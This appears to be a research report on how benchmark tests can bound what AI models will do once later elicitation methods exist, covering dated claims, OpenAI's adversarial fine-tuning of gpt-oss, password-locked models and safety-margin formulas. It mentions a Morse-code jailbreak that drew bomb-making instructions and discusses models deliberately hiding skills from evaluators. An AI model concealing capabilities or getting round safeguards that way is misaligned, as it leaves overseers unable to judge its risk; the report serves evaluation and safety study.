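US guidance on these questions is voluntary and recent. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft practices for automated benchmark tests and, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked which practices are already established and which terms the field should standardise, so it evidently did not consider the conventions settled.

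NIST covers the statistics in a separate report, which it introduces in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions, conflate different meanings of "performance" and misstate the uncertainty.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves tests of agents out of its best-practice document, explaining that they raise further questions about reliability, harness design and the isolated environment in which the agent runs. It refers readers to other guidance, including the NIST draft and a protocol from METR.

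Two of the researchers' three proposals, VERSIO-AI and the Harness Card, cover the tools and the harness, the card in much more detail. Authors following VERSIO-AI also identify the model and the test date. Only the third proposal, PREP-Eval, requires authors to start the record before the test.

### Rewriting a claim

Suppose somebody reads Zhang and colleagues' results and writes, "GPT-5.4 cannot fix more than two-thirds of software bugs." The table shows what a dated version of this sentence needs, with the details Zhang and colleagues published for their most elaborate harness.

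| Item | Where it appears | Details for this test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | VERSIO-AI | GPT-5.4, with no dated version given |
| Access | VERSIO-AI | OpenAI's API |
| Test date | VERSIO-AI | Not given, but between 23 April 2026 and the paper's release in May |
| Reasoning setting | VERSIO-AI | Not given, beyond "default" API settings |
| Tools | Both | A subset relevant to the task, with short descriptions |
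| Harness | Both, with more detail in the Harness Card | Summarises older steps, checks its work at each step and can return to an earlier state |
| Network access | Harness Card | Not given |
| Budget | Harness Card | 50 steps per task and 120 seconds per step |
| Runs and results | VERSIO-AI | Two runs on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 64 and 63 solved |

The test date, late April or May 2026, is inferred. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment after choosing their models from a leaderboard as it stood on 23 April, and they released the paper in May.

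An inability claim also has to list the other methods they tried. GPT-5.4 solved 55 tasks in both runs with a minimal harness, and 59 and 58 with an intermediate one. The sentence then becomes:

In April or May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 100 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using OpenAI's API with default settings. They ran each of three harnesses twice, with one submission per task and a limit of 50 steps. The model solved at most 64 tasks in any run.

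This claim is longer than the original, but a better harness in 2027 could not make it false. It also no longer covers "software bugs" in general. The two runs with the best harness differed by only one task, which shows the score is fairly stable on these 100 tasks. By the usual formula for a 95% margin of error, a different sample of 100 similar bugs could easily give a result 9 points higher or lower. Reporting the one-point difference as the uncertainty would be the kind of mistake NIST warns about.

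The Harness Card has no field for the model version, test date or reasoning setting, and Zhang and colleagues, who designed it, didn't report the dated model version, test date or reasoning setting for their own experiment. The card does have a field for network access, but they didn't report that either. Liu and Han found that models with web access often looked up the published fix on this same benchmark, so a reader can't rule out that some of the 64 solutions came from the internet. Zhang and colleagues could probably fill in all four missing entries in the table from their records in a few minutes, but a reader who needs them in 2028 may have no way to find out.

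## Can tests at release bound what later methods will reach?

A dated claim covers only the methods that testers tried. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a claim that also covers the methods users will have next year. Testers can't run those methods yet, but they can give themselves an advantage that users won't have and hope that it raises the score at least as much as later methods will.

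Let U be the score with the advantage, and let P(t) again be the best score that users' methods give at date t. The tester needs U ≥ P(t) at every date until the developer withdraws the model. Suppose a developer requires safeguards at a score of 20% and U is 12%. If the inequality holds, no later method will take the model past the threshold. The inequality isn't guaranteed to hold, so the argument depends on how much each advantage raises the score.

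A company that hosts a model can keep some advantages over its customers, who can't switch off its filters or fine-tune the model without permission. People who download open weights can do both, so the tester's remaining advantages over them are money, expertise and training data.

### What each advantage reveals

A model that refuses to answer a question scores zero on it, even if it knows the answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. On written questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored 0 because it declined to answer. OpenAI then trained it further, rewarding it for complying, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%. With additional training in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

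Removing refusals also covers tricks that nobody has discovered yet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when a user asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. A tester who never thought of Morse code could still have learned from a no-refusal version that the system was able to give the instructions. But testing a no-refusal version does not show what a better harness would add. In OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss never refused, so removing refusals could not raise its score.

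Fine-tuning on the task can bring out skills that no known prompt reaches. It can also add skills, and *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations may teach the model behaviour it would never have produced on its own. An upper bound that includes these added skills errs on the side of caution. Fine-tuning still misses whatever later tools and harnesses will contribute.

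Extra attempts can stand in for a more reliable method. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 50. A tester who counts any success in 50 attempts therefore allows for a later method that raises the rate per attempt from 1% to 40%. This fails when the current method almost never succeeds. On InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o reached only 51% in ten attempts with the original agent, compared with the 93% it later reached. On the buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo did much worse in 20 attempts with Meta's prompt than in a single attempt with Naptime. In both cases, relying on extra attempts would have set the upper bound too low.

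Attackers can repeat attempts too. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They think this is feasible for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Expert hints show how close a failing model came to succeeding. Suppose an attack has five stages, and the model gets stuck at the third but completes the last two after an expert supplies the missing step. A later method would then need to provide only that step. If the model needs help at four stages, the gap is wider. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly recommends scoring intermediate milestones so that evaluations capture gradual improvement. In OpenAI's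 simulated networks, no model completed any attack without hints. However, hints don't show how hard it will be for a future method to provide the missing step, and the expert who gives a hint supplies part of the skill.

The last advantage is more time for elicitation. Petrov and Volkov (2025) note in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that GPT-4o's improvement on InterCode-CTF took only five weeks of work. A month or two of careful work before release can therefore find much of what users would later discover with existing methods, but it cannot include methods that depend on later inventions.

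### Do outside testers get these advantages?

Outside evaluators often have fewer advantages than the developer, and sometimes few more than a customer has. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build a harness for the model or repeat failed runs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If the period is longer, though, the developer may change the model before release, leaving the evaluators with results for a different version.

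Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the outputs. This can include a version of the model that doesn't refuse, filters that are switched off and the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell a refusal from a real failure. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each output. If a model gives a dangerous short answer once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators could see this from the probabilities without sampling thousands of replies. White-box access adds full use of the model's internal activity and more flexible fine-tuning.

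Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Evaluators may learn how to defeat its safeguards or work out details of its design, and a leak could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks by letting evaluators work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that independent testers also need funding, since a developer alone can't find everything others will elicit.

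### Testing the advantages on hidden skills

When a tester fails to find a skill, nobody normally knows whether the model has it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by deliberately hiding skills. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, using the score with the password as the target.

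In the main experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues tested models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. They used separate problems for locking the models, recovering the skills, and measuring the result.

| What the tester had | How much of the hidden skill came back |
|---|---|
| One to four good demonstrations | Most of it on tasks with long answers |
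| A few hundred good demonstrations | Most of it on multiple-choice questions |
| Good demonstrations from one locked subject | Usually as much as with demonstrations from all subjects |
| Demonstrations from a weaker model | Often far from all of it, however many there were |
| No demonstrations, but a way to mark answers | Most of it on programming and code errors, if the starting answers were good enough |

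Training on 512 good demonstrations was hardly better than training on four, except on the multiple-choice questions. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the model learns less from a single-letter answer than from a full one. On code errors, the model fine-tuned on demonstrations still scored well below what it scored with the password. It had originally learned this task partly by practice with feedback, and it may not have been able to imitate the reference answers well.

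The last row of the table covers reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, a program marked the answers, and the researchers trained the model on the best 64. They repeated this 50 times. The method works only if the model gets some answers right. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at the subject, so it rarely found a good solution and the training recovered less of its performance.

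These results support fine-tuning as a release test when testers have good demonstrations. They give less support for using it to test skills beyond those of any available demonstrator, which may include the most dangerous ones. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their result with weaker demonstrations weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

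Charnock and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) to support the claim that access to a model's internals can help uncover dangerous capabilities that tests of its inputs and outputs miss.

### Is a locked skill like an undiscovered one?

A password-locked model's skill is probably easier to recover than an ordinary model's. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the locked model to do the task well, so the skill was prominent inside it even without the password, while a skill that wasn't trained in deliberately might be less prominent. The lock may also be a simple rule, whereas an ordinary model's failures can depend on the context in complicated ways. Because the locked model was imitating a model that attempted the task, it usually produced at least a few answers worth rewarding.

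Another worry is that fine-tuning creates only a shallow lock, which more fine-tuning easily removes. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models from the start with the password in place. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but fine-tuning still eventually unlocked them with a small number of demonstrations.

The main difference is the kind of help the model lacks. A locked skill needs only the right words in the prompt, whereas most of the large rises described earlier came from harnesses, tools and bigger budgets. GPT-4o's failures on InterCode-CTF came partly from an agent that cut off its history, and a password would not have fixed that. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their method tests only for skills that a prompt could reach. Its results are therefore good evidence about future prompts but weak evidence about future harnesses.

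Password-locked models also poorly represent a model that deliberately conceals a skill and resists attempts to recover it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model with an ability can behave exactly like one without it, so behavioural tests alone give no upper bound unless the model cooperates. The argument assumes that the model can detect every distinction the evaluator can. If it misses one, sufficiently exhaustive questioning will expose the concealment. The paper predicts that adding random noise to a concealing model's weights would restore its real answers, which would give testers with access to the weights another advantage.

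### OpenAI's attempt to simulate an attacker

OpenAI faced the hardest form of this problem in August 2025, when it was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss, which it could not withdraw later. Wallace and colleagues therefore did what an attacker might do and trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They gave this attacker OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, which outsiders don't have. For biology, they removed refusals and trained the model to browse the web and answer specialist questions. They also inserted errors into laboratory protocols and trained the model to find them, because it lagged furthest behind human experts at this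 task. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept a professional-level set for the final test.

OpenAI's researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, another OpenAI model, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four external tests, the two did about equally well overall. In hacking, training raised the score on the professional challenges by a small amount that could be chance, and every version of gpt-oss scored level with o3 or below it.

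The team also tried a majority vote on one multiple-choice biology test, but it did not help. In hacking, neither training on a stronger model's successful solutions nor letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps added more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after this training.

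The biology result is a stronger bound than the hacking result because most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and the team did both. In the hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues report that most failures came from general problems with working as an agent: wasting time on slow commands, making errors in tool use and giving up on promising approaches. Turtayev and colleagues had removed similar obstacles for GPT-4o with a better harness. OpenAI's harness was simple, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate ones, which divide the work among several agents, have improved performance in other studies.

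Another weakness of the comparison with o3 is that it shows gpt-oss is below the High threshold only if o3 is too, and OpenAI's judgement of o3 also depended on the elicitation methods of 2025. A later method could take both models past the threshold without changing their order.

OpenAI also weighed how much gpt-oss would add to existing open models. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. But the team had not fine-tuned those other models, so they could probably do better than the comparison suggests. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little.

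### AISI's protocol

Even a well-resourced team can spend weeks on elicitation and learn little if it runs the experiments badly. AISI has a checklist for its own staff. Researchers first measure a baseline score, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot study. They look for obvious failures in the model's attempts and fix them, make sure it uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that could help. They report the methods that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

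The checklist also guards against tuning to the test set. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and each prompt would solve 40% of such tasks in the long run. If the results were independent, the highest-scoring prompt would score about 53% by chance, but it would average 40% on new tasks. AISI uses separate task sets for elicitation and testing, which reveals the drop. Its researchers also have to prevent data leakage, where information from the test set reaches the people or software doing the tuning, and allow for differences between the two sets.

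An inflated score can cause problems even when the aim is an upper bound, because a tester who keeps a prompt that was only lucky may discard a better one and then get too low a score on the reserved tasks. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record every change they make to a test, the reason for it and its effect. An outsider can use this record to see whether the improvements had levelled off before the tester stopped.

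AISI adjusts its elicitation work to different attackers, who vary in skill, specialist knowledge and computing power. It also hopes elicitation experiments can help forecast future capabilities, but describes this as an area of interest, not an established use.

### Opening the search to other teams

Every team overlooks some methods, and may still overlook them after a longer search. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, the group behind the GPT-4o result on InterCode-CTF, invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two public hacking contests.

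The first competition lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges, 403 registered teams and $7,500 in prizes. The organisers chose challenges expecting their own agent to solve about half, but it solved 14. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19, including a second Palisade entry built on Claude Code. The developers of one of these four spent about 500 hours on their harness, while another participant spent 17 hours adapting existing harnesses. The number of hours spent is therefore a poor guide to how thorough a search has been.

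The second contest had 62 challenges and more than 8,000 registered human teams. An outside agent, CAI, solved 20 challenges, while the best of Palisade's three agents solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its harness for this. Anyone relying on Palisade's agents alone would have badly underestimated what AI could do in that contest.

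Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties", prizes for getting the best performance out of AI on a given task. They suggest that governments fund AI tracks at some of the hundreds of hacking contests held each year, and that developers use open contests to check their own evaluations. Contests also provide human results for comparison. Using results from the second contest, they estimated that AI could solve about half of the challenges that took a typical participant an hour.

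Contests have limits as tests of a particular model. The paper does not say which model each agent used, so CAI's lead may come partly from a better model. Turnout was also low. The organisers invited nine security start-ups to the first contest and none entered, although one they had not invited did. Only two AI teams took part in the second. Skilled attackers have little reason to reveal their methods for a share of $7,500.

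Timing is another problem, because outside teams can use an unreleased model in a contest only if its developer gives them access. A contest with a fixed model would bring the measured score closer to P(t), the best score that known methods can achieve, but it would not show how much methods invented later will add.

### What an inability claim has to assume

More testing can't remove this last gap, because testers can't sample methods that don't exist yet. If a model fails in all 20 harnesses tested, the rule of thumb given earlier suggests that up to 15% of similar harnesses might still succeed. But that calculation assumes the 20 were a random sample, so it doesn't cover harnesses built in 2028, which the tester couldn't have chosen.

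Shah and colleagues have the same difficulty deciding when to stop. They want elicitation comparable to what a motivated attacker would do, but they see "no clear boundary" on how much is enough, since there is always some way to improve a model's performance. A cautious rule would be to put in more effort than an attacker would, but they think this is probably too cautious and a poor use of resources, and they leave the question open.

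Their standard also needs a date, because an attacker in 2028 will be able to download methods that took others years to develop, and a week of work will achieve more than it does today. A test that matches an attacker's effort at release therefore doesn't measure what the same effort will achieve later.

A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous must therefore make several assumptions:

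1. The model cooperated with the test, or the testers used methods that would have exposed any concealment.
2. The testers' advantages raised the score at least as much as new methods will during the period the claim covers.
3. Users won't get the same advantages. For a hosted model, this means that nobody steals the weights and that the developer keeps fine-tuning and its safeguards under control.
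4. The tasks stand in well for the real harm, since testers can't build a weapon to find out whether a model would help.
5. The tested version is close enough to the released one. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which it described as having similar capabilities.

The second assumption is the hardest to check at release, but researchers can test it in hindsight on old models. GPT-4o's ten attempts with the original agent would not have bounded what later methods reached. Fine-tuning or a longer search might have done better, but researchers would have to test that using only the methods available when GPT-4o came out. If developers published their predicted upper bounds, others could compare them with later results and learn which advantages give reliable bounds.

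Few such comparisons exist so far, so it is hard to say how far above a measured score the true limit might be. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses the example of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but even for GPT-2 it is difficult to rule out that later harnesses could make it dangerous. The paper concludes that a developer relying on a model's inability to cause a catastrophe must show a large safety margin.

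## How much room should a threshold leave for methods not yet invented?

Tests at release can't include elicitation methods invented later, so a developer may have to act before its model reaches the dangerous level. The safety margin is the gap between the measured level that triggers action and the level thought dangerous. Davidson and colleagues recommend such a margin but don't calculate how wide it should be. The width depends mostly on how fast elicitation methods improve and how long the test result has to remain valid.

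### Deriving the margin

Compute-equivalent gain treats a better method as if it were extra training compute, and a margin can use the same unit. A model's effective compute is the training compute that would give the same performance using only the methods of the test date. Let C be the model's effective compute when tested, and D the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. If new methods multiply effective compute by g every year, the model reaches C × gᴴ after H years. It stays below the dangerous level for that long only if

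C × gᴴ < D

The developer therefore has to act once C reaches D / gᴴ. The number gᴴ is the margin factor.

Suppose g is 3. If a result has to hold for six months, the factor is 3^0.5, or about 1.7, so the developer acts when the model reaches 58% of the dangerous level. If it has to hold for three years, the factor is 3³, or 27, so the developer acts at less than 4% of that level. The table adds a lower and a higher assumed value of g.

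| Assumed yearly growth, g | Factor for six months | Factor for one year | Factor for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 27 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 6 | 216 |

Because H is an exponent, doubling the period squares the factor. The error from misjudging g grows in the same way. A developer that assumes g is 2 when it is 6 sets its six-month margin too narrow by a factor of 1.7, and its three-year margin too narrow by a factor of 27. Shorter validity periods therefore need narrower margins and reduce the effect of a wrong guess about g.

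H has to cover both the time between tests and the time needed to act on the results. If a developer retests every six months and then needs two months to analyse the results and install safeguards, H is eight months. With g at 3, the two extra months raise the factor from 1.7 to 2.1.

The same formula can show how long a result stays valid. A model at one-tenth of the dangerous level would take 3.3 years to reach it if g is 2, 2.1 years if g is 3, and 1.3 years if g is 6.

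Open weights are harder to set a threshold for because H has no natural end. A company hosting a model can set H to six months and then retest, but one that publishes weights needs a result that holds for as long as people use them. If g stayed above 1 forever, no finite margin would be enough, so the developer has to argue that the gains will level off or that the danger will fall as defences improve. Stolen weights create the same problem, so a short H for a hosted model also assumes good security.

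### From compute to a test score

Developers usually set thresholds as test scores, because nobody can measure a model's effective compute directly. To convert a margin in effective compute into a score, a developer needs a curve that shows how the score rises with training compute. It can fit this curve by testing several of its own models with the same elicitation methods. A template safety framework on METR's website includes a similar step, in which the developer uses scaling laws to forecast how much training compute would take its models past the thresholds.

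Lifland, Becker and Campos fitted one such curve in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a March 2024 write-up for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation. Their S-shaped curve is based on scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On this curve, ten times more training compute multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 3.2.

Suppose a score of 50% on HumanEval indicated a dangerous capability, although the benchmark does not test for one. If g is 3, the developer would have to act at 43% if the result must hold for six months, and at 16% if it must hold for three years. If g could be between 2 and 6, the six-month trigger would lie between 39% and 46%, and the three-year trigger between 6% and 26%.

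These figures are less exact than they look, because real models' scores don't fall exactly on the curve. In the data behind it, PaLM scored 26% and GPT-3.5 scored 48%, although PaLM probably used slightly more training compute. That gap of about 22 points is larger than any of the six-month margins above. A curve for a single model family would probably fit better, but a developer has only a few models to draw it from.

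The conversion fails if the score jumps. Suppose an attack has ten stages and the model must complete all of them. If it gets each stage right half the time, it completes the attack in about 0.1% of attempts. At 80% per stage it completes 11%, and at 90% it completes 35%. A tester who runs 100 attempts when the model is at 50% per stage will probably see none succeed, and a score of zero doesn't show how close the model is to being dangerous. Scoring each stage separately gives a smoother curve. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Schaeffer and colleagues showing that a jump on one measure can be a smooth rise on another. It also cites Owen's finding that training compute predicts aggregate performance on a large set of tasks but not performance on individual ones. Setting a margin is therefore particularly hard when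 a threshold depends on a single task.

A saturated test causes the opposite problem. When scores are near 100%, a large difference in effective compute may change the score by less than rerunning the test would.

Davidson and colleagues explain that a method can appear to have an enormous compute-equivalent gain because extra compute barely helps with the task. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a task that requires taking actions on the internet. A far larger model without internet access would struggle to match GPT-4 with it, so no realistic amount of training compute represents the gain. The margin for such tasks has to come from testing the model with the tool.

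Task length may be a better scale than percentages because it has no ceiling at 100%. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tested models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If that relationship holds, a margin of a given factor in training compute always shortens the permitted task length by the same proportion. The tests still need tasks long enough to measure the horizon.

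### How fast do methods improve?

Lifland and colleagues made the most direct attempt to estimate g. They listed published enhancements from 2020 to 2023, estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each, and adjusted it for an imagined "average task". For example, they put the gain from WebGPT's browser at about 20 for question answering, but reduced the figure to 8 because they judged that the browser helps with only some kinds of work.

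The hardest part was estimating the methods' combined gain. The paper sorts the methods into five groups and combines them with a formula that counts the largest gain in full and each further group less. By October 2023, the groups' total gains were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Multiplying these gives about 860 million, whereas the formula gives about 46,000. In May 2020, the only method listed was putting solved examples in the prompt, with a gain of 26. The combined gain therefore rose from 26 to about 46,000 in under three and a half years, or roughly tenfold a year.

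The formula depends on a "composability constant", a guess about how well methods from different groups combine. The table shows the yearly growth the paper reports for four values it describes as defensible, and the margin factors that would follow.

| Composability constant | Yearly growth, g | Factor for six months | Factor for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 4 | 2.0 | About 60 |
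| 0.45 | About 6 | 2.5 | About 250 |
| 0.6 (their choice) | About 10 | 3.2 | About 1,000 |
| 0.8 | About 40 | 6.3 | About 63,000 |

For a three-year claim, one uncertain guess changes the margin a thousandfold. Little evidence was available to narrow that guess, because few papers report results for several methods both separately and together. Two agent methods, ReAct and LATS, had been expected to overlap almost completely. But on a question-answering test, ReAct alone had a gain of about 4, LATS alone about 400, and the two together about 1,800, slightly more than the product of their separate gains.

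Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, and mainly conclude that the data are insufficient. Later methods often used more compute per answer, so some of the growth comes from the extra compute. The estimate also leaves out methods whose gains nobody could quantify. Their expectation that these errors roughly cancel is also a guess.

An experiment by METR (2024) points to a much lower figure. To inform the size of safety margins, METR built four harnesses that roughly retraced a year of its own progress and ran them on 195 tasks. The simplest gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 only a command line and Python. The most elaborate added browsing, file-editing and other tools, and had the model propose eight actions at each step while a second model chose the best. GPT-4's success rate rose from 30% to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

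OpenAI's own further training had made a bigger difference. With METR's simplest harness, the raw GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version solved 30%. That training changed the weights, so this is not a gain on a fixed model. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise a model's performance dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

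METR's result gives a very rough estimate of g. In METR's best harness, GPT-4 scored roughly 25 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, about the same gain as OpenAI's further training had produced. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5 Turbo, though OpenAI has not published the figures. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the 8 points that one team gained in one year correspond to about a doubling of compute, which makes g about 2. The result is so noisy that the true value could be 1, meaning no gain. A whole field of researchers would also find more improvements than one team would.

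More recent results on bug fixing suggest a g close to 1. Neither the 35 harness releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested nor the year of Claude Code updates in Liu and Han's small comparison brought a detectable gain. The rise in GPT-4o's score on InterCode-CTF would imply a very large g if treated as a trend, but most of that gain came from methods already known when the model was released. A developer that tests carefully at release can exclude such gains from g, which should cover only what new methods add.

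Estimates of general progress in AI are different from g, though easily mistaken for it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute developers need to train a new model to an existing level of capability falls 16-fold or 60-fold each year, depending on the method of averaging. These figures are little help in predicting how much an old model will improve.

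### A forecast that separates weak and strong elicitation

Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well future models would do with a simple harness and with the best harnesses available. Their forecasts show how much difference elicitation made when the paper appeared in February 2025, and whether researchers could predict that difference a year ahead. They don't measure g, because they concern new frontier models.

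Pimpale and colleagues first fitted a straight line relating a frontier model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this rating to benchmark scores. In a trial on 38 older models, the method's typical error for frontier models was about 9.5 percentage points, but some of the periods tested were only two months long.

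The low-elicitation forecast used results from 17 models run in a harness with a command line, Python and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecast also used the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the first harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | When 90% was expected, low and high |
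|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 and March 2026 |
| Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | 55% | 66% | June 2027 and December 2026 |

The last column gives the gain from strong elicitation as the equivalent time in model development, which was almost two years on SWE-bench Verified and about six months on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think the Cybench gap was smaller because people had put far less effort into that benchmark. They had no high-elicitation data for their third benchmark, RE-Bench, which measures research engineering in machine learning. They forecast a RE-Bench score of 0.73 by January 2026, where 1 is the level of human experts.

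The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too cautious. In July 2025, six months before the forecast date, the SWE-bench team announced a score of 65% with a harness of only 100 lines. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they might underestimate progress because their method did not account for models trained to reason at length before answering.

The predicted 33-point gap between weak and strong elicitation also looks too wide for at least one later model. In Liu and Han's 2026 tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored about 83% in the first run with a command-line harness and with each of two much more elaborate ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the tests left out the hardest tasks and none of the harnesses was tuned to the benchmark. The high forecast of 87% is harder to judge, because the benchmark is contaminated and a score near that level could partly reflect memorised answers.

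A margin based on the early 2025 gap would have been too wide for DeepSeek's model on this benchmark. A developer would also have been wrong to assume that a simple harness would mean slow progress, because the models themselves improved faster than expected.

### Will the gains shrink or grow?

Developers increasingly build successful methods into training. A model that already reasons step by step gains little from a prompt asking it to, and Lifland and colleagues mention OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 benefits less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did. A new model therefore needs a smaller margin, because its first test already includes the gain. Users may still find just as much improvement in an older model trained without the method.

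The main reason to expect later gains for a fixed model to be smaller is that the easiest improvements come first. Davidson and colleagues think majority voting and picking the highest-rated answer may be one-time gains, since there may be no much better way to choose among answers. They expect more progress in tools, agent designs and ways of producing training examples.

The total gain may also have a ceiling. Lifland and colleagues consider it practically impossible to enhance GPT-2 enough to match GPT-4 at competitive programming, which by their figures caps the total gain for that task below 10,000. If so, the 63,000-fold growth in the last row of their table could not happen on such a task. When g is likely to fall, the developer should multiply separate yearly gains instead of using gᴴ. For example, gains of 3, 2 and 1.5 in successive years give a three-year factor of 9, compared with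 27 if g stays at 3.

Some methods, such as step-by-step reasoning, help stronger models more. Davidson and colleagues also note that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. A strong model may therefore gain more from methods not yet invented than a weak one would, and a margin based on GPT-3.5 could be too narrow for it. But for the same reason, methods developed for 2028 models may do little for a model released in 2026. Researchers usually work on the newest models, so published results tend to show g for frontier models but not the slowdown on older ones.

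Finding better elicitation methods could also become easier. Models can already write and revise harnesses for other models, so someone with an old open-weight model may be able to keep improving its performance long after researchers have lost interest. The gains for a fixed model probably shrink over time, but nobody has followed one for long enough to say how quickly.

### Alternatives to a margin

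A developer can also reduce its reliance on g. The table compares a margin with three other approaches.

| Approach | What the developer has to judge | With a hosted model | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | How fast methods improve, and how scores relate to compute | A narrow margin may be enough | The necessary width is very uncertain |
| Expiry date with retesting | How long a result can be trusted | Works if the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model | The developer can retest but not recall |
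| Treating the model as over the line unless tests rule it out | What counts as ruling it out | May restrict many harmless models | May prevent release |
| Safeguards that don't depend on inability | How well the safeguards resist attack | Can work even if the model is dangerous | Users can remove most of them |

An expiry date makes H short. After six months, say, the claim lapses unless the developer retests the model with current methods. Retesting replaces a forecast with a measurement, but the threshold still needs a margin. If a powerful method is published a week after the test, the old result stays in force for almost six months. The developer can shorten this gap by also retesting after any major new method. The work grows with the number of models in service, and every retest needs careful elicitation, which few testers now have time for.

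The precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to treat the model as dangerous unless it has good evidence that the model isn't. This improves incentives, because weak tests leave the stricter safeguards in place, whereas under an ordinary threshold a developer that tests badly gets a low score and fewer obligations. But the phrase "cannot rule out" is difficult to apply. Read literally, it would cover almost every model, since it is hard to rule out that later harnesses could make even GPT-2 dangerous. Any workable version has to specify how much evidence is enough, for how long and against which methods, so it includes a margin even if nobody calculates one.

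Safeguards such as filters, checks on who uses the model and security against theft of the weights can also protect the public without any claim about what the model can't do. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor requests and outputs, and stop risky enhancements by restricting features or limiting how often a customer can use the model. They think this could reduce the need for a margin and for exhaustive elicitation. A developer that watches how customers use its model may notice a new harness before the next scheduled test.

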